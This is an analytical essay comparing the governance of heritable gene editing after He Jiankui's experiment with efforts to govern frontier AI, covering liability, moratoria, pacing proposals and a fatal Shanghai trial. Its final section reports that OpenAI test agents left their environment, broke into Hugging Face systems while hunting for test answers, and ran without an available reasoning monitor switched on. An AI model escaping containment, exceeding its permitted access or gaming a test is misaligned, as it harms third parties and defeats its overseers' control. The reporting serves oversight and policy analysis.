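The 1% figure is invented, and a real company could lose more than the fine. Customers may leave, staff may resign and victims may sue. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which could cost more than the fine. But regulators often impose much less than the maximum. New York's fine is still too small to matter much for any shortcut worth more than a few minutes of revenue. It may be enough to make a company file its paperwork on time, because honest paperwork costs little, but it is too small to achieve the law's more difficult aim of making companies careful.

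He Jiankui's fine was less than half of New York's maximum for a first violation, but his punishment was far heavier because he was held personally responsible and went to prison. When a company is fined, its shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who chose to skip a safety check may already have collected a bonus for releasing the model early.

### Personal liability for executives

Legislators could close that gap by making senior managers personally liable. Company law has precedents. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company have had to certify its accounts, and either can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false report. China's Amendment XI allows up to ten years in prison for those responsible when a company seriously misleads shareholders, including a controlling shareholder who directs the deception. An AI law could require one executive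 to sign each safety filing and approve each especially dangerous experiment. Britain's fertility law similarly requires every licence to name a "person responsible".

Responsibility in the AI candidates is spread over hundreds of people. Naming the responsible executive in advance solves that problem and makes it harder for a company to blame a junior engineer. But the executive must have the power to stop the work, or the company will appoint someone just to take the blame.

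The main objection to criminal penalties is that fear of prison makes people hide mistakes. AI companies have published many of their own incidents, and regulators would know much less if every disclosure could become evidence against the person who made it. Severe liability could also drive careful people out of jobs at these companies and leave those jobs to people who worry less about risk. Criminal liability should therefore be narrow. It could cover executives who knowingly lie to a regulator, defy an order to stop, or have monitoring disabled in breach of an approved plan. For honest containment failures, it would make more sense to fine the company heavily and give executives who took reasonable care a defence.

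Prosecuting individuals can also distract from the pressures that led them to take risks. After the Shenzhen verdict, Benjamin Hurlbut warned that He Jiankui's punishment should not stop people from examining the role of other scientists and their wider environment. In AI, those pressures include competition to release models first. Jailing one executive would not remove that pressure, because a successor would face the same investors and rivals.

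## Moratorium calls and international bodies

A Chinese court could punish He Jiankui because he had worked in China, but no international body had that power. Most of the international response took the form of statements and advice. Between 2018 and 2025, six groups of scientists and officials, none of which could bind a government, set out when, if ever, anyone should create another gene-edited child.

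### Six statements in seven years

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit were the first to respond, on 26 November 2018. The National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018) was cautious and noted that the criteria for trials of embryo editing had been "the subject of much debate". By the end of the summit, after hearing He Jiankui speak, the organisers called his work irresponsible and recommended an independent assessment of his claims. But they also concluded that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials", meaning a series of steps from the laboratory to patients. These would include standards for laboratory evidence, checks on doctors' competence and enforceable rules of professional conduct.

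The organisers had also quietly dropped their 2015 condition that there be broad agreement in society before any clinical use. According to the National Academies, the 2018 conditions included independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up and "attention to societal effects". A research team could meet that last condition without public agreement to its plans.

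In the journal *Nature* on 13 March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They came from seven countries (Los Angeles Times, 2019) and included Eric Lander, who headed a large genetics institute in Massachusetts, and Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing. According to the Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, the proposal covered implanting edited embryos and creating children from edited eggs or sperm, but not laboratory research or somatic editing.

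Lander's group proposed that governments first pledge to allow no clinical use of heritable gene editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally, evaluated it openly and found broad support among its people. European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing* reports that the group preferred voluntary national pledges to a treaty. The US National Institutes of Health supported the idea, but no group of governments adopted the pledge.

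The American academies and Britain's Royal Society chose the pathway instead and set up an international commission to define it. In September 2020 the commission concluded that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could edit embryos precisely and reliably without unwanted changes. It said countries that then wanted to go ahead should limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene. Doctors would only change the harmful version of the gene to a common healthy one, and would only treat couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected, genetically related child. Very few couples would qualify, such as those in which both partners have cystic fibrosis. The couples in He Jiankui's experiment would not have qualified, because HIV is not a genetic disease. The commission's conditions were the most exact of any, but governments did not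 have to follow them.

WHO put more emphasis on institutions. Its committee of 18 experts first met in March 2019, and that July the organisation's director-general urged regulators everywhere not to allow further work until they had properly considered the implications. The committee's framework, published in July 2021, describes the tools governments already have, including laws, research funding, patents and professional rules, and works through hypothetical cases such as a clinic that sells unproven treatments. The committee also asked WHO to expand the registry, set up a way to report suspect research confidentially, and review the recommendations within three years. All of this was advice and did not bind WHO's member governments.

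In March 2023 the organisers of a third summit, in London, called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being. They thought it lacked both the safety evidence and the governance it needed, and they left open whether anyone should ever use it. In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy societies called for a ten-year international moratorium, twice as long as the one Lander's group had suggested. The societies' members mostly work on somatic treatments, which another scandal over edited babies could discredit. The societies have some influence over their members but none over a private clinic that doesn't care about its reputation among scientists.

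### The Oviedo Convention

One binding treaty already existed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that now has 46 member states, opened the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997. Article 13 allows doctors to change a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they don't aim to alter the genome of any descendants. The article sets no expiry date or conditions for ending the ban.

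About 30 countries have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany have never signed it. British governments found its limits on embryo research too strict, while German critics thought it gave too little protection to people who cannot consent to research. Countries outside Europe can join by invitation, but neither China nor the United States has joined. Members must punish violations under their own laws, and a private person can't sue in the European Court of Human Rights for a breach of the convention. The convention would not have applied to He Jiankui, but it does mean that a member state's change of policy is not a purely domestic matter.

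### Whether to call it a moratorium

Supporters of the 2019 call wanted an unambiguous limit. Lander told an American radio network that starting with a moratorium "brings an important clarity to the thing", according to BioSpace's *Leading Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing*. Jennifer Doudna, another inventor of CRISPR editing and the best-known opponent of the call, preferred strict conditions, which would leave editing possible for couples who might one day benefit. Other critics, quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, shared Alta Charo's doubt that a moratorium would have deterred He Jiankui.

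In practice the two positions were close, because a moratorium that ends when certain conditions are met forbids the same things today as a set of conditions that nobody can yet meet. They differ in who decides when the work can go ahead, and this difference is a good argument for Lander's side. Governments must publicly decide to lift a moratorium, but a scientist can privately conclude that a project meets a list of conditions, as He Jiankui claimed to have done.

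The fixed period was a weaker part of the proposal. If governments had adopted a five-year moratorium in March 2019, it would have expired in March 2024, when editing embryos was still unsafe. They would have had to extend it or rely on the second-stage conditions, which would have reopened the argument with Doudna.

Some campaigners made the more basic objection that scientists should not set the terms alone. During the Hong Kong summit, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) protested that He Jiankui had violated the condition of broad societal consensus, which the summit's organisers were about to leave out. Ten of the 14 members of the organising committee were scientists or physicians, including Matthew Porteus, who had known of He's plans since January and told no authority. The other four worked in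 ethics, law or politics.

Nobody has said how to measure a broad societal consensus or how many countries would have to share it. Without a measure, the condition might never be met, which suits people who want a permanent ban. A government might also announce that its own public had agreed. Lander's group accepted some of that risk by leaving each country to judge its own consensus.

### Why no new treaty followed

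Hardly anyone with influence proposed a treaty. Lander's group wanted pledges, and the commission and the WHO committee mainly wanted better national oversight. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) argued that neither a moratorium nor national and international law was likely to work. It proposed an "informed adaptive consensus" among scientists, clinicians and others in the field, supported by existing indirect regulation. This would be easier to update than a treaty, but it depends on the profession policing itself, which He Jiankui's "circle of trust" had failed to do.

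The experience with cloning was also discouraging. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty to ban cloning babies, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States and others wanted to ban cloning embryos for research as well, but Britain and China refused. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. A treaty on germline editing would probably reopen the same dispute, because governments still disagree about embryo research.

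Europe responded better to cloning. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, and by January 1998 the Council of Europe had opened for signature a protocol to the Oviedo Convention that banned human cloning. Its members had just finished the main convention, so they only had to add a short text to it. In 2018, governments had no worldwide convention on genetics to extend in this way.

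WHO was the obvious place to negotiate a treaty, but it has struggled even with the smaller tasks its committee gave it. It does not seem to have launched the second phase of the registry. Three years after the committee asked for a confidential way to report suspect research, Barlevy and colleagues were still recommending that someone create one. WHO also does not appear to have published the three-year review, which was due by July 2024. A treaty would be more expensive and controversial than these tasks, since it would need inspectors and agreement on embryo research. The COVID-19 pandemic took up much of WHO's attention in these years, but the delays continued after it.

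Governments also had little reason to hurry. Only three edited children were known, all born in China, and China had changed its law. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate, and it would have banned something that few people wanted to do and many countries already prohibited.

### Calls to halt or slow frontier AI

AI companies, by contrast, have strong reasons to continue the work that critics want them to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.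 The companies did not pause, and governments did not intervene.

One weakness of the pause was that it could end after six months whatever researchers had learned. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers might agree to stop together, notes that the early calls were not linked to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought developers should pause if such tests found sufficiently dangerous abilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too limited to teach researchers much about controlling later ones, but he thinks today's models would make the extra time worth having.

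In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The gene-editing summit had set nearly the same conditions in 2015, and they are just as hard to measure. The conservative campaign group Turning Point USA reported more than 29,000 signatures, including those of Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Trade unions and religious groups have also joined the debate. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, among others, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI.

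The next major call came in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In a response reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it expected the world to need pacing "at some point in the future".

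On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored the AI laws of New York, Illinois and California called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Amodei's essay, published later that month, proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where competition law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page White House accord that President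 Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

| Call | Backers | When would the halt or slowdown end? | Means of checking | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Researchers, executives and members of the public | After at least six months | Verification demanded, no method set | No pause |
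| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Scientists, public figures and members of the public | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | None set | No ban |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 AI company employees | No slowdown requested yet | Tools still to be developed | More detailed proposals |
| Legislators' statement, September 2026 | Five sponsors of state AI laws | When safety has clearly overtaken capabilities | Independent third parties | No joint framework |
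| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive | No fixed end | Evaluators inside each company | Anthropic has started the first step |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | No slowdown requested | Outside evaluators and independent board oversight | Signed, but not legally binding |

### Conditions that someone could check

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits with a more exact condition. Developers would not train models past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, and then the next limit would apply. Like the 2020 commission's approach to embryo editing, this ties permission to a technical result rather than a date. The milestone matters more than the limit, and Pachocki has not yet defined one that all developers accept.

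In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support limiting perplexity but prefer other proposals, partly because companies could game the limit. It would depend partly on pretraining loss, and they note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might appear to be within the limit.

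Outside evaluators could catch tricks like that, but the first results show that much depends on what they are allowed to publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, gives METR's main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR was free to disclose that it had done so. An embryologist's rivals can test a child's DNA themselves, but a rival AI company would have to take METR's word that Anthropic was keeping to a limit, and might not slow down on that basis.

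ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. At the end of that month, Amodei announced two voluntary steps. Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve future models. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

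Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14-day wait before its researchers use a new model to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The wait is short, and researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have more effect. The company's three unreleased models came one or two months apart, so at that rate the next model might be ready before researchers could use its predecessor to help build it.

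The six-week delay is the most concrete result of any of these calls, but it came from a company acting alone, which remains in charge of its own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to industry self-regulation and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Campaigners had made a similar complaint about the gene-editing summits, but the conflict of interest is larger in AI because most of the Hong Kong organisers had no product that depended on germline editing, while the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work for companies that earn their money from AI.

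Competition between countries makes a general halt even harder. China lost almost nothing by forbidding gene-edited babies, and no other country gained by allowing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead wants American law to limit the pace of development, together with export controls and talks with China. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would deal with the aftermath of accidents, as does the notification convention that followed Chernobyl.

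## What the germline reforms achieved by 2026

The obvious aim of the response to He Jiankui's experiment was to prevent another birth from an edited embryo. By early December 2026, nobody had confirmed one since the second woman in his experiment gave birth in 2019. That is a good result, but it is a success for the reforms only if they caused it. The reforms also had wider aims. Nearly all the new rules allowed some laboratory research on embryos, so that research should have survived. China also rebuilt ethics review for all research on people, so its hospitals should now be running other gene-editing trials more carefully.

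### The record since 2019

The court that sentenced He Jiankui in December 2019 confirmed the third birth. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says some people take the twins' apparent good health as a sign that embryo editing is safe. Their apparent health is weak evidence, because no independent doctor seems to have published an examination of any of the three children.

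Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist at a state fertility centre in Moscow, made the best-known attempt to follow He Jiankui. In June 2019 Rebrikov said he wanted to disable CCR5, the gene He Jiankui had edited, in the embryos of women whose HIV drugs were not working well, but he soon switched to a form of inherited deafness. When both parents are deaf because of the same faulty gene, GJB2, all their embryos inherit the condition, so screening cannot find an unaffected one. Rebrikov found five such couples and began practising on donated eggs, but said he would not start a pregnancy without official permission. In October the Russian health ministry called clinical use premature, in line with WHO's position, and Rebrikov does not appear to have gone any further.

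The Russian ministry's handling of Rebrikov's plan is probably the best evidence that the international response did some good. Russian law on embryo editing was vague, so the ministry could have ignored the plan, and WHO's director-general had urged regulators only three months earlier not to allow such work. But Rebrikov announced his plan and asked for permission first, which He Jiankui had not done.

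He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and returned to gene editing within months. That November he announced a laboratory in Beijing to develop treatments for genetic diseases, starting with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which destroys the muscles of young boys. Hong Kong approved a visa for him in February 2023, then cancelled it because officials suspected he had made false statements in the application. In September a private college in Wuhan made him the first director of its institute of genetic medicine. He also proposed in 2023 to test a mutation that may protect against Alzheimer's disease, first in mice and then in human embryos that could not develop, and said no pregnancy would follow.

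He Jiankui doesn't seem ashamed. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein's” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* quotes posts from his X account, including "Get in luddite, we're going gene editing". Cathy Tie, a Canadian entrepreneur who was his partner in 2025, ran the account for a while. Tie said that China would not let him leave. If he is staying away from fertility clinics, the new criminal offence and the authorities' attention are more likely reasons than other scientists' opinion of him.

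### Why there were no more births

The new rules explain China's record better than other countries' records. Britain's ban dates from 2009 and the American budget clause from 2015, so scientists in both countries faced much the same law before and after the scandal.

Attempts to create gene-edited babies were also rare before the reforms, with only one known between 2012, when biologists adapted CRISPR for gene editing, and 2018. If such attempts came at random about once every six years, the chance of seeing none in the next eight would be about one in four, even without reforms. That estimate rests on a single case. The tools have become cheaper and better since 2018, which makes the absence of known attempts somewhat stronger evidence that the reforms worked, but still far from proof.

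Professional shame probably played a part. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories. Such an agreement can restrain people who need their colleagues' approval to publish and win grants, but it never covered everyone. In China, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) had already reported using one of the newer editing tools on embryos that fertility clinics could not use, in *Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos*.

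Technical failure gave careful scientists another reason to wait. The original CRISPR tool, CRISPR–Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, and early embryos repair such cuts poorly. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which up to half of the cells developed chromosome errors, and calls using this tool for heritable editing "a highly implausible proposition". But poor results did not deter He Jiankui, who transferred an embryo he knew he had only partly edited.

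Demand was weak too, since screening works for most couples who carry a genetic disease. The closest thing to a test of demand is mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors replace an egg's faulty mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy, with a donor's. Mitochondria carry a little DNA, so a daughter can pass the change on. Britain legalised the procedure in 2015, and by July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births. Strict licensing kept the number down, but this still suggests that even a legal and fairly safe germline treatment would have few patients at first.

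Weak demand and bad tools were probably the main reasons more people didn't try to create gene-edited children. The rules and the shame mattered mainly for the few who would have gone ahead despite these obstacles, such as Rebrikov and He Jiankui. Someone may also have created an edited child in secret, since a private clinic would have no reason to register the work as He Jiankui did.

Better evidence could separate these explanations.

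| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| New rules | Attempts move to countries with weak laws, or resume soon after a government relaxes a ban |
| Professional shame | Attempts resume once respected scientists endorse them, with the law unchanged |
| Technical failure | Attempts resume as soon as editing becomes reliable |
| Weak demand | Clinics record few requests from couples whom screening cannot help |
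| Hidden attempts | Genetic tests or whistle-blowers reveal older children with edited genes |

Clinics could start recording those requests now at little cost. The rest depends largely on what happens as the technology improves, and some of that has already started.

### The start-ups

In 2025 a handful of American start-ups announced plans to edit human embryos. Tie co-founded one of them, Manhattan Genomics (briefly called Manhattan Project), with Eriona Hysolli, who had worked in George Church's laboratory at Harvard. They recruited fertility doctors and reproductive biologists as advisers. The company stopped work at the end of the year after its founders fell out. Hysolli blamed a separate entity that Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, and Tie called the dispute a matter of corporate governance. In March 2026 Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, which by September was testing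 its technique on cells in New York, as Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*.

Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be safe. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. A smaller company, Bootstrap Bio, has considered running its first tests in Honduras.

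Tie hopes to get round the federal block on trials with "right to try" laws, which let patients take drugs that the FDA has not approved. The federal version, from 2018, covers only people with life-threatening illnesses who have run out of approved treatments, and only drugs that have completed a first safety trial. Some states have gone further. Montana's law, for example, also covers patients who are not dying.

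The plan looks weak. No embryo-editing treatment can complete an American safety trial while Congress bars the FDA from considering one, and a state cannot exempt a company from federal drug law. It is also unclear who the patient would be, since the parents may be healthy and the child does not exist yet. Origin also plans to offer mitochondrial replacement, only if Congress or a state legislature legalises it.

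These companies are useful evidence about the quiet years. Some respected scientists now support them. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, who has edited human embryos at a university in Oregon, publicly endorsed Manhattan Genomics' aim of preventing inherited disease. The stigma has weakened, yet none of the companies has announced a pregnancy. They are looking for legal loopholes and considering foreign sites, which suggests the law restrains them. They also lack a technique that works well enough to use.

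### The Columbia experiment

On 1 June 2026 Jerabek and colleagues, in Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University, posted a preprint on base editing, a gentler technique that cuts only one strand of the DNA and changes a single letter. They tried it on PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and on two genes for fetal haemoglobin. They picked these genes because other scientists had studied them thoroughly. The team had no plan to start a pregnancy.

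The editing was efficient. When the team injected the editor as a protein, 61% of the cells they tested had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9, 23% had it in one and 16% in neither. The two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells they checked. With CRISPR–Cas9, by contrast, more than a third of the tests at the target sites gave no readable result, a likely sign of missing or broken DNA.

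Other results would worry doctors. Seven of nine embryos were mosaics, with different edits in different cells, so a clinic that tested a few cells could not be sure what the rest of the embryo carried. The guide molecule that directed the editor to the haemoglobin genes also caused edits at 11 of 14 other sites the team examined. At the worst of these, about 37% of the DNA readings showed a change. The PCSK9 guide was far more accurate. When the team injected the editor as RNA instead of protein, all 19 embryos stopped developing early.

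The preprint called clinical use "premature", but some coverage was more enthusiastic. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026) said that gene-edited embryos "may now be a reality", although Chinese scientists had been editing embryos for years. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticised the team for releasing the work before peer review, because this could make the technique look safer and more inevitable than it was.

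The final paper, published in *Nature* on 9 September, partly vindicated that criticism. In June the team had reported no large deletions after base editing. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* says the team now reported some, though much less often than with CRISPR–Cas9. Egli said it was not currently possible to edit embryos safely for patients, and he expected the study to discourage clinics from trying.

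The experiment also shows how little American law requires of this research. For about 30 years, Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so private funders, including the embryo-screening company Genomic Prediction, paid for the experiment. No law requires universities to send such work to their ethics committees, though they usually do, and Egli said that Columbia's committee had reviewed this experiment.

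Laboratory research has fared well under the reforms. Later in June, a team led by Kathy Niakan at Cambridge published *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*. The team used base editing to switch off the NANOG gene in human embryos, which it grew for about a week. Embryos without the gene could not form the cells that become the body. They also behaved differently from mouse embryos, so scientists could not have learned this from mice alone.

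### The case for and against the companies

The medical case for embryo editing rests on couples for whom embryo screening is not enough. A few, such as Rebrikov's deaf couples, can only produce affected embryos. Others produce too few healthy embryos for a good chance of a birth, and Jerabek and colleagues accept that editing might give these couples more embryos to use. The number of parents with treated genetic diseases will also grow. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients whose own cells doctors have edited can still pass the mutation on. Egli argues that correcting one embryo would be far more efficient than treating billions of cells after the disease has developed.

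Emre Seli of Yale called the Columbia work a conceptual breakthrough, and Greg Neely of the University of Sydney found it more careful and ethical than earlier attempts, according to China Science Daily's *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑* (2026). Neither scientist's comments endorsed starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the same article, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely worries that the results might inspire rich people to try base editing on their own embryos.

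Critics mainly answer that the need is too small to justify the risk. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, cite a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethical questions, and repeat the call for a moratorium of at least ten years. Komor fears that editing to prevent disease will open the way to editing for enhancement. The Center for Genetics and Society also objects to respectable institutions giving Tie a platform, as the Hastings Center did when it invited her to debate a Harvard law professor in April 2026.

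The critics have the better argument for now, mainly because of Columbia's own results. Their argument would weaken if someone solved mosaicism and unintended edits, since the small number of patients is a poor reason to refuse them a safe treatment. The companies could strengthen their case by publishing their failures and promising not to work in countries with weaker rules.

### A child's death in Shanghai

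In July 2026 reporters revealed that a six-year-old girl had died on 31 March 2025 after an experimental gene-editing treatment at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. The treatment edited somatic cells, so the bans on implanting edited embryos did not apply, but the ethics rules that China had rewritten since 2018 did.

The girl had Snijders Blok–Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder that delays development. It has no effective treatment, but CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* describes her condition as not life-threatening. In July 2023 her family asked Qiu Zilong, a neuroscientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school, to develop a treatment for her. They paid more than $800,000 towards it, according to Borrell (2026), whose investigation for *Science* and Retraction Watch exposed the death. The hospital's ethics committee approved the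 trial in January 2025, and doctors treated the girl, its only patient, in March.

A team from the Shanghai government published its findings on 13 November 2026. According to the Xinhua news agency, the hospital's scientific review was inadequate, its ethics review was lax, and the family's consent was flawed. The researchers had been slow to pass on safety results and had hidden conflicts of interest. Some of those involved had accepted money and goods from the family worth about 1.06 million yuan (roughly $150,000). The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) adds that the scientists failed to flag warning signs from tests on primates. Their paper on the laboratory work, which *Nature* published in February 2026, did not mention that the child had died.

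The Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene therapy trial characterised by hype and hubris* attributes her death to an immune reaction to the huge dose of virus that carried the editor, and to too little immune suppression, so base editing itself may not have killed her. The piece cites James Wilson, who led the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died after a similar infusion, so the danger was not new.

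Patients sometimes die in honest and careful trials, so a death alone would not show that the reforms had failed. The findings about review, consent and conflicts of interest are stronger evidence of failure, because these were among the main failings in He Jiankui's case. This time a real committee followed the required steps but still let a badly prepared trial go ahead. Science Media Centre Spain noted that nobody had updated the trial's registry entry since 2025, so anyone who looked it up would not have learned of the death.

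The State Council's regulation took effect 13 months after the girl died. Had it been in force earlier, it might have made a difference, because the health ministry's experts would have had about two months to look at the trial before the injection. But they would not necessarily have done so in time, and they might not have seen the primate results.

The authorities acted fairly quickly once the story was out. Within four months the university had dismissed Qiu and a colleague, and officials had barred both from public research programmes for five years, penalised the hospital and ordered inspections of similar trials in the city. Caixin read this as a signal of stricter regulation. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) reports a second case, in which the Shanghai company HuidaGene disclosed on 5 August that a child with Duchenne muscular dystrophy had died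 a year earlier.

### Lessons for a profitable technology

Germline editing had no legal customers and no reliable product in these years. Bad tools and weak demand are two of the likeliest reasons there were no further births, and neither applies to frontier AI, which already works and sells well. The lack of births is therefore weak evidence of whether similar rules could restrain AI companies.

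Somatic editing is a closer comparison to AI development than germline editing is. It involves desperate families who will pay, companies that hope to sell treatments, and a government that wants the industry to grow. Its rules also depend heavily on committees inside the institutions that run the trials, much as AI developers review their own experiments. That arrangement failed in Shanghai, and outsiders learned of the failure only because reporters investigated. Somatic trials are far more common than attempts at germline editing, so more of them will go wrong under any rules, but the same is true of AI experiments.

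The case of the start-ups is more hopeful, because investors' money has so far not overcome the American block on clinical trials. But the block has been tested only against small companies with nothing to sell, and Congress passed it before they existed. Congress would have to pass an equivalent limit on AI over the opposition of companies that already have large revenues and many customers.

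## The July 2026 OpenAI breach and the response to it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach injured nobody, but it became the first large test of governing AI research in response to incidents. By early December it had led to bills, inquiries and lawsuits, but apparently no new law.

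### The breach and its discovery

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, so it had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse. Most of the damage came from a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest public model at the time, played a smaller part. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) for the test, and that about 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

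The agents were searching for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that breaking in did not improve their scores and that most of them already had the correct answers. Some agents declined to join in.

The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then, the company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with its public models, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but did not know whose system it was.

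Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. It then switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A law that simply demanded more safeguards could make it harder for victims of future attacks to investigate them.

OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Staff linked the alarm to the disclosure the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that its models were responsible. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) confirms that Hugging Face had already contained the attack when OpenAI got in touch. A victim with weaker monitoring might have learned of the break-in only from OpenAI, about ten days after it began.

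### OpenAI's report and promised changes

The admission left a lot out. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged reporters' questions the day before. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research published a separate investigation the same day.

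Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the most damaging part of the report. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. In early July, agents overloaded and knocked out part of the company's own infrastructure. The security team repaired it and allowed the hacking tests to resume, but the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

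OpenAI also had a monitoring system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not turned it on for these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI could have used the system to prevent the breach.

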